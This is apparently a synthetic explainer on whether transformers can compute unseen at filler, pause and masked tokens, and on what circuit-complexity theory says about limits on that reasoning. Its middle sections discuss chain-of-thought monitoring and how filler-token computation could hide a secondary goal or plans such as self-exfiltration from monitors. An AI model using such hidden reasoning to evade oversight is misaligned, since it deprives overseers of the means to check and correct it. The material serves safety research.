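# Hidden computation at token positions the training loss does not score

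## What a transformer computes at each token, and what the training loss asks of it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does the same fixed amount of processing at each one. Often the output at a token becomes the next word of a reply. At other tokens nobody uses the output, such as the words of a user's question or a row of dots that an experimenter has put between a question and its answer. The rest of the computation can still use the internal results at those tokens, so a model could use them to make progress on an answer without writing any of it down.

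Researchers have studied this possibility since the early 2020s, partly in the hope of getting better answers from the same model and partly out of concern about oversight. Several safety methods depend on reading a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and computation at a row of dots would not appear there. Developers often leave these tokens out of the loss, the number that training reduces. Researchers disagree about whether that omission matters, and the answer depends on some details of how transformers work.

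### Layers and the residual stream

A model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then updates the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, arrange the results in a grid with one vector for each combination of token and layer. A *position* is one column of that grid, which represents one place in the token sequence and its internal states at every layer.

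Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a result that one layer writes into it remains available to much later layers unless some layer deletes it.

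In large models the residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors used to encode tokens and produce predictions mostly use a small fraction of them. A position therefore has room for results unrelated to its own token or prediction. Elhage and colleagues also expect this space to be in high demand, because the neurons and attention heads that communicate through the stream far outnumber its dimensions.

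After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) points out that to produce token K+1, the model computes K vectors in each layer, one for each preceding token, and takes its prediction from the last of them. The amount of computation behind a word therefore depends on how many tokens come before it, regardless of how hard the word is to predict. Adding ten tokens adds ten vectors in every layer, whatever the tokens contain.

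### Attention and the key-value cache

For attention, each layer computes three further vectors at every position. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the intuition: the query represents the information sought, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value is the content it contributes. The layer compares the query at position t with the keys at positions 1 to t, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

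$$\text{out}_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad a_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the length of the key vectors. This attention is called *causal* because the sums stop at t. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training imposes this limit because later tokens do not exist yet when a model generates text. Nothing later can change the keys and values at a position, so software computes them once and stores them in the *key-value cache*. The model processes the whole prompt in parallel to fill the cache, then produces the reply one token at a time, with each new position attending to the stored entries.

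A later position gets information from an earlier one only through those keys and values. Qin and colleagues showed this by editing the cache of Gemma-3-27B, an open model. For a prompt of the form "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", they replaced some of the values stored for Alice with values from a prompt about a woman called Daisy. The text of the prompt stayed the same. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now answered that Beth's mother was Daisy.

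Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, stress that the cache carries nothing beyond what the model could recompute from the tokens. A row of dots could still matter, because the cache entries at each dot depend on the whole sequence up to that point, including the question. They can therefore differ between questions even though the dots are the same. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that in two large open models, attention carries information from the question into the filler tokens and on to the answer.

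Causality also prevents a position before the question from doing work specific to that question. In the tasks of Qin and colleagues, the facts came before the question. The models mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link, then chained the links together once the question arrived, though family trees were a partial exception. Dots after the question can do work specific to it, but attention in each layer works on vectors from the layer below. Information therefore moves to later positions and up the layers but never back down, which limits how many sequential steps extra tokens can add.

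### The loss and its mask

The usual training loss for a language model is an average penalty on its next-token predictions:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The x's are the tokens of a training text, p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and S is the set of positions whose predictions count toward the loss. The penalty is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 when it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 when it gave 0.01. The *loss mask* specifies which positions belong to S, and a position outside S is *unsupervised*. An unsupervised position still goes through every layer, and later positions attend to it as usual.

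At position t the model predicts token t+1, and software normally attaches the mask to the token being predicted. The documentation of Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, describes this one-token shift and the label −100, which marks a target to be ignored. So when a developer masks a whole prompt, the loss still scores the last prompt position, because its target is the first token of the response. In a chat format that position usually holds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the loss scores none of the positions that hold the user's own words.

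To see what a mask removes, write $\ell_j$ for the penalty at position j and $h_i$ for the internal state at position i. Training works backwards from the loss to a gradient, which gives the direction in which each state, and each weight that produced it, should change to bring the loss down. For a scored position i it has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=\frac{1}{|S|}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i}+\sum_{j\in S,\;j>i}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}\Big)$$

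The term with $\ell_i$ comes from the position's own prediction. The sum comes from later predictions, which depend on position i through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make the same split and identify the later terms as the signal that trains a model to prepare for future tokens. Removing position i from S removes its own term but leaves the sum. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain this in *EKLAV* for their own method, which shows a model a teacher's written reasoning and computes the loss only on the final answer. The reasoning tokens have no direct loss, but the answer's loss can still produce a gradient at every one of them.

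### A question, three dots and an answer

If each number and symbol is one token, the sequence "12 + 30 + 45 = . . . 87" has ten tokens. The question fills positions 1 to 6, the dots fill 7 to 9, and the answer is at position 10. With no mask, the loss includes all nine predictions. If every token except the answer is masked, S contains only position 9, where the model predicts 87.

| Position | Token there | Token to predict | Penalties that reach its state, no mask | With the mask |
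| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | start of the question | next symbol | its own and all later ones, up to ℓ₉ | ℓ₉ |
| 6 | = | dot | ℓ₆, ℓ₇, ℓ₈, ℓ₉ | ℓ₉ |
| 7 | dot | dot | ℓ₇, ℓ₈, ℓ₉ | ℓ₉ |
| 8 | dot | dot | ℓ₈, ℓ₉ | ℓ₉ |
| 9 | dot | 87 | ℓ₉ | ℓ₉ |

Suppose a lower layer at position 8 computes 12 + 30 = 42 and writes the result to the residual stream. The 42 does not help predict another dot, so ℓ₈ does not reinforce that computation. However, a higher layer at position 9 can attend to position 8, retrieve the 42, add 45 and raise the probability of 87. This lowers ℓ₉, and the gradient of ℓ₉ flows back through the same attention connection and strengthens the weights that computed the 42. This can happen with or without the mask.

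Without the mask, the loss averages ℓ₉ with eight other terms, and the upper layers at position 8 must also predict a dot. The mask makes ℓ₉ the entire loss, so even an absurd prediction at position 8 doesn't increase it. Masking the dots probably makes little difference, because a model soon learns that a dot follows a dot, and the gradient of a loss term shrinks as the probability of the correct token approaches one. Words in a real question never become that predictable, so predicting them continues to produce gradients throughout training, and masking them could matter more. Experiments that vary the loss mask test how far this reasoning holds in practice.

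The top layer's output at position 8 affects only the prediction at position 8, because no later attention layer can use it. Under the mask that output gets no gradient, but a partial sum that first appeared there could not have contributed to the answer under either loss.

The last dot also differs from the others because the model predicts the answer there, so the mask leaves only the first two of the three dots unsupervised, along with the equals sign before them. Goyal and colleagues' loss for pause tokens works the same way. It skips every position whose *next* token is a pause, so it scores the prediction at the last pause in a run but not the one at the ordinary token just before the run.

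Wu and colleagues tested how much the signal from later predictions can achieve with the opposite procedure. They deleted that signal and kept each position's own, which they call myopic training. In one experiment, every position receives a random number, and its target is sometimes that same number and sometimes a sum of sines computed from the ten numbers before it. The efficient solution is to compute the sine of each number at the position where it arrives, although that position's own target never uses it. Two-layer transformers with normal training learned to do this, and Wu and colleagues could read the sine from the internal state. When the sum was the target 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 with normal training, 1.03 with myopic training, and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

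The results on ordinary text were less clear. In small models such as GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found little sign of *pre-caching*, in which a position computes things that only later positions need. Their results fitted better with *breadcrumbs*, in which the features that best serve a position's own prediction also happen to help later ones. Pre-caching became more important as models grew and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. With 2.8 billion parameters, that model is still very small by current standards, so the upward trend is probably more useful than the result for small models.

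### Where unsupervised positions occur

During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, the training loss scores almost every position, because each token serves as both an input and a target. The usual exception is padding, the blank tokens added to make all texts in a batch the same length.

Masks become routine in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of prompts with good responses. Computing the loss only on the response is called *prompt masking*. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call it common but note that prompt tokens can also be given partial weight. Some services let users set a small prompt weight, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service used 0.01 by default until it removed the setting in January 2024. Hugging Face's tool excludes the prompt from the loss by default when a dataset stores prompts and completions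 separately, and developers must turn this off to train on the full sequence.

Recent models follow the same practice with variations. The fine-tuning in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies the loss to the assistant's reasoning and final answer and labels every token of the system prompt and user message −100. *Motif 3* (2026) also limits the loss to assistant responses, and does the same for an additional objective in which the model predicts several tokens ahead. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the loss covers every assistant turn for the version of the model that answers directly, but only the last assistant turn for the version that reasons first, so the assistant's earlier replies become unsupervised context. The developers then reuse each conversation up to five times with a different turn as the target, so the same reply can be unsupervised in one training example and supervised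 in another.

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt according to a reward. Many attempts also contain text the model didn't write, such as database query results or passages from a search engine. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the standard rule that the loss covers only tokens the model produced. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to retrieved passages. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, explains that training would otherwise reward the model for memorising rows of the database. It masks every query result out of the loss but keeps the results visible to attention, because later steps depend on them.

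Under this rule, the loss does not score a row of dots supplied by an experimenter. It does score dots the model writes during reinforcement learning, as it does any other output, including every word of a chain of thought.

Developers add pause tokens to give the model more computation before it answers, and they leave the prediction of those tokens out of the loss. Goyal and colleagues insert them in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and argue that training a model to predict its own pauses would only be a distraction. For prompts and tool outputs, the lack of supervision is a side effect of choosing what text the model should learn to produce. It is also only partial, because the model's weights come largely from pretraining, where similar text did count towards the loss.

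### Fillers, pauses and fed-back thoughts

A *filler token* belongs to a fixed sequence that carries no information about the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) use the same sequence for every question, such as the counting numbers or a fixed list of animals, and compare accuracy with and without it. They caution that better accuracy does not necessarily indicate extra computation, because inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention patterns, and the tokens might act as a cue about how to answer.

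A *pause token* is a new vocabulary item with its own learned vector, and the model is trained with it. Tests with filler tokens often use a model that was not trained to use them. The literature does not use the two terms consistently. For example, *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses "filler tokens" for any token without a predefined meaning, including pause tokens.

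Written chain of thought differs from both because it feeds results from the top of the stack back into the bottom. When a model writes "42", that token enters the bottom layer at the following position, where the whole stack can build on it. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add one word each time. Much of the calculation may never reach the board, but the words that do let the next round start from where the last one ended. A dot has the same content whatever the model has worked out, even if the model generates the dot itself, so any partial result at that position has to travel through the cache.

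*Continuous thoughts* feed the top-layer vector back in as the next input without turning it into a word. *OneLatent* (2026) writes this operation as $e_\ell \leftarrow h_{\ell-1}$, meaning that the hidden state from one position overwrites the input vector of the next. Each step sends a vector that isn't readable as text through all the layers again, so the method adds depth by design. Fillers, pauses and masked prompts have no such loop, and it is much harder to determine how much a model can do with them.

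## The main views on whether extra tokens let models reason unseen

A row of dots adds a good deal of computation even without a loop back to the bottom layer, and researchers disagree about what that computation achieves. Some think it cannot replace written reasoning on hard problems. Others point to recent models that already give better answers after meaningless tokens, and one group has tried to read what the models compute at those tokens. Sceptics doubt that much of the gain comes from extra problem-solving. Several researchers accept parts of more than one view.

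### Extra tokens add width, not depth

*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the plainest case for a limit on unseen reasoning. It responds to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), in which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained transformers to solve certain problems using rows of dots. The post's author first thought the result suggested that models could reason at length in secret, but later came to see it as evidence against this.

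The argument starts from the fact that information never moves back down the layers. Three filler dots in a row receive nearly the same inputs, except for their positions, and each has the same number of layers above it. A model can divide a problem among them, for instance by checking different combinations of numbers at different dots, and a higher layer can then pick the combination that works. But the model cannot use the second dot to continue from the top layer's result at the first. The author compares using filler tokens to making a model's layers bigger, and using a chain of thought to adding layers.

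*Parallel width* is the amount of computing that can happen side by side, and *serial depth* is the largest number of steps that must happen one after another. Depth is harder to replace, because one worker can always do side-by-side jobs in turn, but extra workers can't speed up a job in which each step needs the result of the last. A model can sometimes get around this by working out the second step for every possible outcome of the first and discarding all but one. But the number of branches grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible outcomes at each step, covering three steps takes a thousand branches.

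A commenter under the post accepted the limit but thought it left more room than the title implies. A model that can spread one difficult step over many dots might complete it in fewer layers, leaving more layers for further steps. Filler could then help with problems that look heavily sequential, unless even the shortest route to the answer has too many steps for the model's layers. The post's author also concedes that some frontier models have over a hundred layers, enough for a non-trivial amount of hidden sequential work.

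The limit on how long a model can reason without writing anything down is good for oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe written reasoning as a model's working memory. Because only text carries results from late layers back to early ones, any long enough sequence of steps has to pass through it. A model that planned a sophisticated cyberattack, or tried to copy its own weights secretly, would probably need such a sequence and would leave part of it in writing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises it as saying that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation once a task is hard enough, so the model has to reveal it. Brown-Cohen,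 Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, have since turned the idea into a number that researchers can calculate for a given architecture.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *necessity* from a *propensity* to think out loud. Current models often write down reasoning they don't need, which helps monitors catch misbehaviour, but further training could remove the habit. Necessity should last longer because it comes from the architecture. But they acknowledge that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that the written part of a plan may look innocent while the incriminating part stays in the internal states. A model could also start using words in ways that people can't decode. They think this is not yet a serious problem, because pretraining on human text strongly inclines models to use words as people do.

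### Models already work over meaningless tokens

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, accepts the layer limit but argues that filler can help even with very sequential work such as mathematics. He makes models answer maths problems immediately, a test condition called *no-CoT*, and in some runs puts a count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Earlier commercial models gained nothing from such filler, but many recent ones solve more problems with it, without special training. Researchers call this gain in accuracy the *uplift*.

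Greenblatt is interested in the ability a model needs in order to benefit from extra tokens. Nothing in a list of numbers indicates which part of the problem to work on at which number, so the model has to allocate the work itself, somewhat flexibly. He called this very basic meta-cognition, then conceded to commenters that he should have hedged the term more. He was also struck by how late the discovery came, since Claude Opus 3, a model several generations old by then, already benefited from having the problem statement repeated. Ideally, he writes, researchers would not take so long to find such abilities after they emerge.

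Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, argues that models are getting better at combining facts without writing out the steps. One of his questions is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which requires a model to retrieve one fact (86) and use it to look up another (radon). The researcher Leo Gao predicted in 2023 that models would continue to struggle with this kind of task. Greenblatt concludes that the prediction was wrong and expects further improvement.

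Baherwani and colleagues use the term *invisible reasoning* for computation that affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the output. One pass through the model produces thousands of internal vectors but only a single token, so they expect that some useful reasoning never needs to be written out. They also see commercial reasons for invisible reasoning to spread. Memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes its reply but not how fast it reads a prompt, and it improves more slowly than raw computing power, so a company can serve answers more cheaply by moving work from writing to reading. Rivals also can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the output. Baherwani and colleagues mostly failed to strengthen the effect by training, so they base their forecast that it will spread on these incentives and on the expectation that larger models will have more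 spare capacity.

The safety concern is that a model could use the same filler tokens to pursue a second goal. Baherwani and colleagues instruct models to multiply two numbers, but to reply "N/A" if the product meets a hidden condition, such as being odd. The filler looks identical whether or not a model checks the condition, so reading it does not reveal the check. They present this as evidence of a capability and do not claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic case.

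### Hidden from the text but readable inside

Brauer, Verdun and Marks argue in *Reading Between the Dots* that pessimism about monitoring is incomplete because it ignores the model's internal states, which developers can examine along with the text. They treat monitorability as a property of everything a model computes, not just the tokens it writes.

Auditors can expect some success in reading the hidden steps, because work at a dot can help with the answer only if the internal states there hold something that later positions can retrieve. A tool called the *logit lens* takes a vector from an earlier layer, converts it into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer, and lists the most likely tokens. Suppose the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. An auditor who applied the lens at the dots would hope to find 74 and 6, and then 80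 close to the answer. Brauer and colleagues argue that simple tools of this kind recover most of the hidden steps on such questions, without labels or extra training. The tools can also help explain a mistake, for example by showing that a model retrieved both numbers but never added them.

Brauer and colleagues restrict the claim to tasks whose steps have names, such as a number, a city or an element, and to models with no incentive to hide anything. The logit lens misses work done in attention patterns, or in directions of the residual stream that correspond to no words. An intention to deceive is harder to find than an atomic number, and they leave open whether their method could find one, or whether a model trained to disguise its computation could defeat it. Outsiders also can't use the method on closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, because it needs the full internal states.

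All of this is consistent with the layer limit. On one task, the computation over dots looked more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread across extra positions, than like a written derivation.

### Gains without extra problem-solving

Extra tokens also disturb a model in ways that have nothing to do with the question, and the disturbance alone might improve its answers. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, give the most detailed argument for this. They insert a long string of meaningless characters, such as slashes, between the system prompt and the question. Attention weights must sum to one, so the slashes take some weight away from the meaningful tokens. And because the slashes are all alike, they contribute roughly the same vector everywhere in return. The attention output at each meaningful token becomes approximately

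$$\text{out}_{\text{new}}=\lambda\cdot\text{out}+b$$

where λ is a factor below one and b is a nearly constant push. In the first feedforward network, fewer values then sit near zero and more are large. Shi and colleagues suggest that this helps with reasoning because digits, operators and conjunctions have unusually many values near zero to begin with.

They then remove the slashes, directly push the near-zero values away from zero, and find similar gains. This doesn't prove that the slashes work in the same way, but it removes the need to suppose that the model computes anything at them. However, the finding covers only slashes placed before the question, where causal attention prevents the model from working on it, and models that were free to write out their solutions. Greenblatt's filler comes after the question, and his models must answer at once.

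A comment on Redwood Research's blog points to a way to tell the two explanations apart. If filler helps by letting a model do more computation on the question, it should have no effect at the start of a prompt, before the question appears. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed there on their tasks, but Shi and colleagues found a gain on theirs. Probably both effects are real, and the filler's placement affects which one an experiment detects.

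Other sceptics think that filler changes how a model treats the task. One commenter under *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, argues that a fixed string ought to be useless or harmful because it carries no information about any particular problem. The commenter suggests that where filler does help, the input may look so odd that the model sends a hard question to a more capable part of its network. Similarly, a reader of Greenblatt's post asked whether filler might just signal that the situation calls for a correct answer. Greenblatt tested this by telling a model it would get filler and then supplying none, which left its accuracy close to the baseline. Calling the tokens distractors did not change the gain from filler. These results count against a simple effect of suggestion, but they don't rule out a shift in attention, which the tokens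 themselves would cause whatever the prompt called them.

Baherwani and colleagues accept part of the sceptics' case. In one of their tests, the gain survived when they prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, so the gain could not have come from work on the question. In another, lists of ordinary words made a model write at length instead of giving a short answer, and its score collapsed. This drop came from a change in behaviour and is little evidence of how well the model can calculate.

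Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, argue that models can use filler positions as working space. They note that small models gain most, which would make sense if those models lack capacity, and that filler positions sometimes attend to the question or the answer options. Neither point is decisive, since a model can attend to a question without making progress on it. They also found that filler works much better before the word "Answer:" than after it, which they attribute to an effect of format: models tend to continue a run of filler with more filler.

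### Where the views part

Researchers who disagree about depth differ on how much a model can do within its existing layers and how many steps supposedly sequential tasks really need. Nobody in this debate claims that filler adds layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, expect unwritten depth to grow slowly as standard transformers scale. They think it could increase greatly in designs that feed internal states back into the model.

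It was unclear from the start whether models must be taught to use filler tokens. When commercial models gained nothing from them, Pfau and colleagues warned that this might reflect a limit in principle or might change with scale. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* says it would be surprising if a model learned a general method by accident in reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's results suggest that models do learn something useful without being deliberately taught, and Jang and colleagues report that models pick it up gradually over ordinary training. If so, developers can't prevent this ability just by not training for it.

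The lack of a training loss at these positions gets much less attention. It could leave a position free for other computation, but it can't be required if the ability to use extra tokens already develops in pretraining, which scores nearly every position. It may not be sufficient either, since Baherwani and colleagues trained an open model with reinforcement learning that counted only the answer tokens, and the model gained no lasting advantage from filler.

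The views also differ on what the internal states contain. In Brauer and colleagues' account, the states at the dots hold results specific to the question. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that these states might hold several candidate answers at once. If the dots only supply a constant push, as in Shi and colleagues' account of the slashes, their states should be interchangeable, and moving them from one question to another should not change the answer.

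*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three reasons an overseer may not learn what they need from a model's written reasoning: it omits the relevant information, it is illegible, or the monitor misjudges it. A better monitor may help with the last two, but no monitor can recover a calculation from a row of dots that would look the same without it. An overseer who can see only the text therefore has to rely on the necessity argument, which protects them only if dangerous plans need more sequential steps than a model can complete without writing.

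## How many steps in sequence extra tokens can add

A model's layers limit its unwritten reasoning because of how attention works. Some long searches can still fit within this limit because they need only a few steps in sequence.

### The longest path through the layers

Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the state at position i after layer l. In a causal transformer with L layers,

$$h_i^{(l)}=F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}\big),\qquad l=1,\dots,L$$

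where $F_l$ stands for the attention and the feedforward network of layer l. The state on the left always sits one layer above the states on the right, so a result can move to a later position only by also moving up a layer. After L moves it is at the top. A path from the question to the answer can zigzag across many dots or stay at one position, and either way it has at most L steps.

When a model writes a token that carries a result, it can process that result again from the bottom layer. Writing T such tokens before the answer therefore allows up to (T + 1)L steps in sequence, where L is the number of layers. In a model with 96 layers, 100 filler dots leave the limit at 96 steps, while 100 tokens that carry results raise it to 9,696.

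The limit is measured in layers. Within one layer, attention can combine thousands of positions at once, and a feedforward network can look up a stored fact. A model with 96 layers may therefore perform more or fewer than 96 steps as a person would count them.

### A search that splits into pairs

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list sum to zero. A list of 12 numbers has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. A person would probably go through the pairs one by one, checking whether the negative of each pair's sum is in the rest of the list. An idealised transformer with 66 dots after the list can do the search in three layers.

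In the first layer, each dot uses its position number to select a pair. One dot, for example, attends to the fourth and sixth numbers, 21 and 5, and the feedforward network adds them and flips the sign to get −26. In the second layer, the same dot searches the list for −26, finds it, and stores a flag. The other dots do the same with their own pairs in parallel. In the third layer, the position that predicts the answer attends to all 66 dots and checks for flags. It finds three, because 21, 5 and −26 can be paired in three ways.

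A list of 100 numbers would need 4,950 dots but still only three layers. Without dots, the model would have to run all these tests at the few positions that can see the whole list, each with a handful of attention heads. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that in the version Pfau and colleagues used for training, a model with six heads had up to 364 triples to check.

### A chain of moves

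Other problems don't split up so easily. Suppose five cups are shuffled by a list of moves, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up. Move A shifts the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in place 2 to place 3, and the cup in place 3 back to place 1. Move B does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. A cup that starts in place 2 ends in place 4 if A comes first, and in place 3 if B comes first. Because the order matters, counting how often each move occurs is not enough.

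Moves like these can produce 60 arrangements, together called A5. A dial with 60 settings has as many outcomes but is much easier to track. Each turn moves the dial some number of clicks, and the order of the turns doesn't matter, so a model can add up all the clicks at once.

The obvious method for the cups takes one step per move. A faster method combines neighboring moves in pairs, then combines the results in the same way until one move is left. Eight moves take three rounds, and 128 moves take seven. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. A model could try to skip rounds by preparing for every possible combination of moves, but four moves already have 60⁴ combinations, or almost 13 million.

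### Three classes of circuit

Complexity theorists describe this difference with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. Depth corresponds roughly to a transformer's number of layers, and size to the total work it can do across all positions. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so a complexity class describes how circuits grow with the input length n. In all three classes below, size may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

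| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of what it can compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two long binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Counting, sorting, multiplication, the dial |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows as log n | The cups, evaluating a logical formula |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting easy. AC0 has no such gate, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that it cannot compute *parity* (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). TC0 can, so it is strictly more powerful than AC0. NC1 contains everything in TC0. The cups problem is among the hardest in NC1, so a TC0 circuit family that solved it at every length would make the two classes equal, but the standard conjecture is that they differ.

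The complexity class that fits a transformer depends on its numerical precision. To count flags across n positions, attention takes an average, and the averages for 10 and 11 flags differ by only 1/n. If the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits, this difference becomes too small to represent as n grows, and one pass through the model stays within AC0. If the number of bits grows as log n, the model can count, and one pass stays within TC0. Real models fit neither description neatly, because their precision is fixed, often at 16 bits, but numbering a million positions takes only about 20.

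### What filler adds at a fixed depth

These classes set an upper limit on what a transformer can do with filler, but they do not show that filler adds anything below that limit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gave the first proof that it does. The proof covers models with constant precision and a *width* (the length of the vector at each position) that grows as log n. These models can compute everything in AC0 with a polynomial number of pause tokens, but strictly less without them.

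In the proof, each pause token represents one gate or wire of a circuit, and its position encoding specifies its connections. One transformer layer copies gate values to the wires, and the next combines the wire values at each gate, so two transformer layers reproduce one circuit layer. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the whole model without pauses, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits, so it cannot solve them.

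This result allows a separate, freely designed model for every input length. London and Kanade also consider the more realistic case in which one simple procedure must generate all the models. For that case, they could prove a gain only with a fixed number of layers and a *quasi-polynomial* number of pauses, such as $n^{\log_2 n}$, which is about 10³⁰ for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

When precision grows as log n, models with pauses compute exactly TC0. London and Kanade could not prove that models without pauses compute less, because mathematicians know very little about which problems need large TC0 circuits. The best known lower bounds on the number of wires grow only slightly faster than n, while a circuit that simulates attention already needs about n² wires.

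They also proved that pauses cannot replace layers. At constant precision, for any number of layers, there is a larger number at which models can solve problems that the shallower models cannot, even when both can use any polynomial number of pauses. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) reached TC0 in a different way and answered a question that Pfau and colleagues had left open. They showed that, with a polynomial number of blank padding tokens, the transformers they studied solve exactly the problems in TC0. These transformers have a fixed number of layers, a fixed width, and numbers with about log n bits, and the same weights work for inputs of every length. They use *averaging hard attention*, in which each head divides its weight equally among only the best-matching positions.

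The construction starts from a logical formula, such as "there are positions i, j and m whose numbers sum to zero". Each padding token holds one possible assignment of values to the variables, so a formula with k variables takes nᵏ tokens. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula, so more deeply nested formulas require more layers. For the list of 12 numbers, this general method would use 12³ = 1,728 tokens, compared with 66 for the pair search, which uses attention to find the third number.

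*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these results depend on the idealised model. Under the paper's assumptions, hard attention and ordinary softmax attention are equally powerful, and extra width adds no power once each position has enough bits to encode its location in the sequence. Whether the model reaches AC0 or TC0 still depends on its numerical precision, and depth still matters. A model can go beyond TC0 by repeating a block of its layers more times on longer inputs, but this adds depth, which padding alone does not.

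Padding can also make up for a drawback of causal attention, which is that only the last token of a question can attend to all of it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a causal model can reproduce one in which all tokens attend to each other by using n padding tokens per layer.

London and Kanade found some support for this when they trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. With causal attention and no pauses, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting all tokens attend to each other kept accuracy nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and a causal model with one pause per bit did better still. But all these models needed hints during training. For the model with pauses, the loss also scored each pause on whether the string contained at least a certain number of ones. When the loss covered only the final answer, no model beat chance at any length, so a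 model can fail to learn to use positions that the loss leaves free for computation.

A polynomial number of tokens can also be far more than is practical. London and Kanade acknowledge that filler tokens may have to outnumber input tokens by orders of magnitude.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ is still open

The claim that a fixed number of layers cannot track the cups at every length, however much filler is added, depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. As of early December 2026, it appears that no one has proved they are. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) listed the question as open in September, but AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that autumn, so its status could change quickly.

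*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results from October 7, has 40 entries in theoretical computer science. They include the Unique Games Conjecture but no separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the proof gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes, and he thinks P versus NP is still far out of reach. Aaronson wrote the next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

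If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, Merrill and Sabharwal's result would imply that some fixed number of layers, with enough padding, could track the cups at every length, though the number of layers or tokens might be far too large to matter in practice. A particular model would still be limited to L steps, because that limit comes from the wiring and does not depend on any conjecture.

### Replacing a chain of thought with filler

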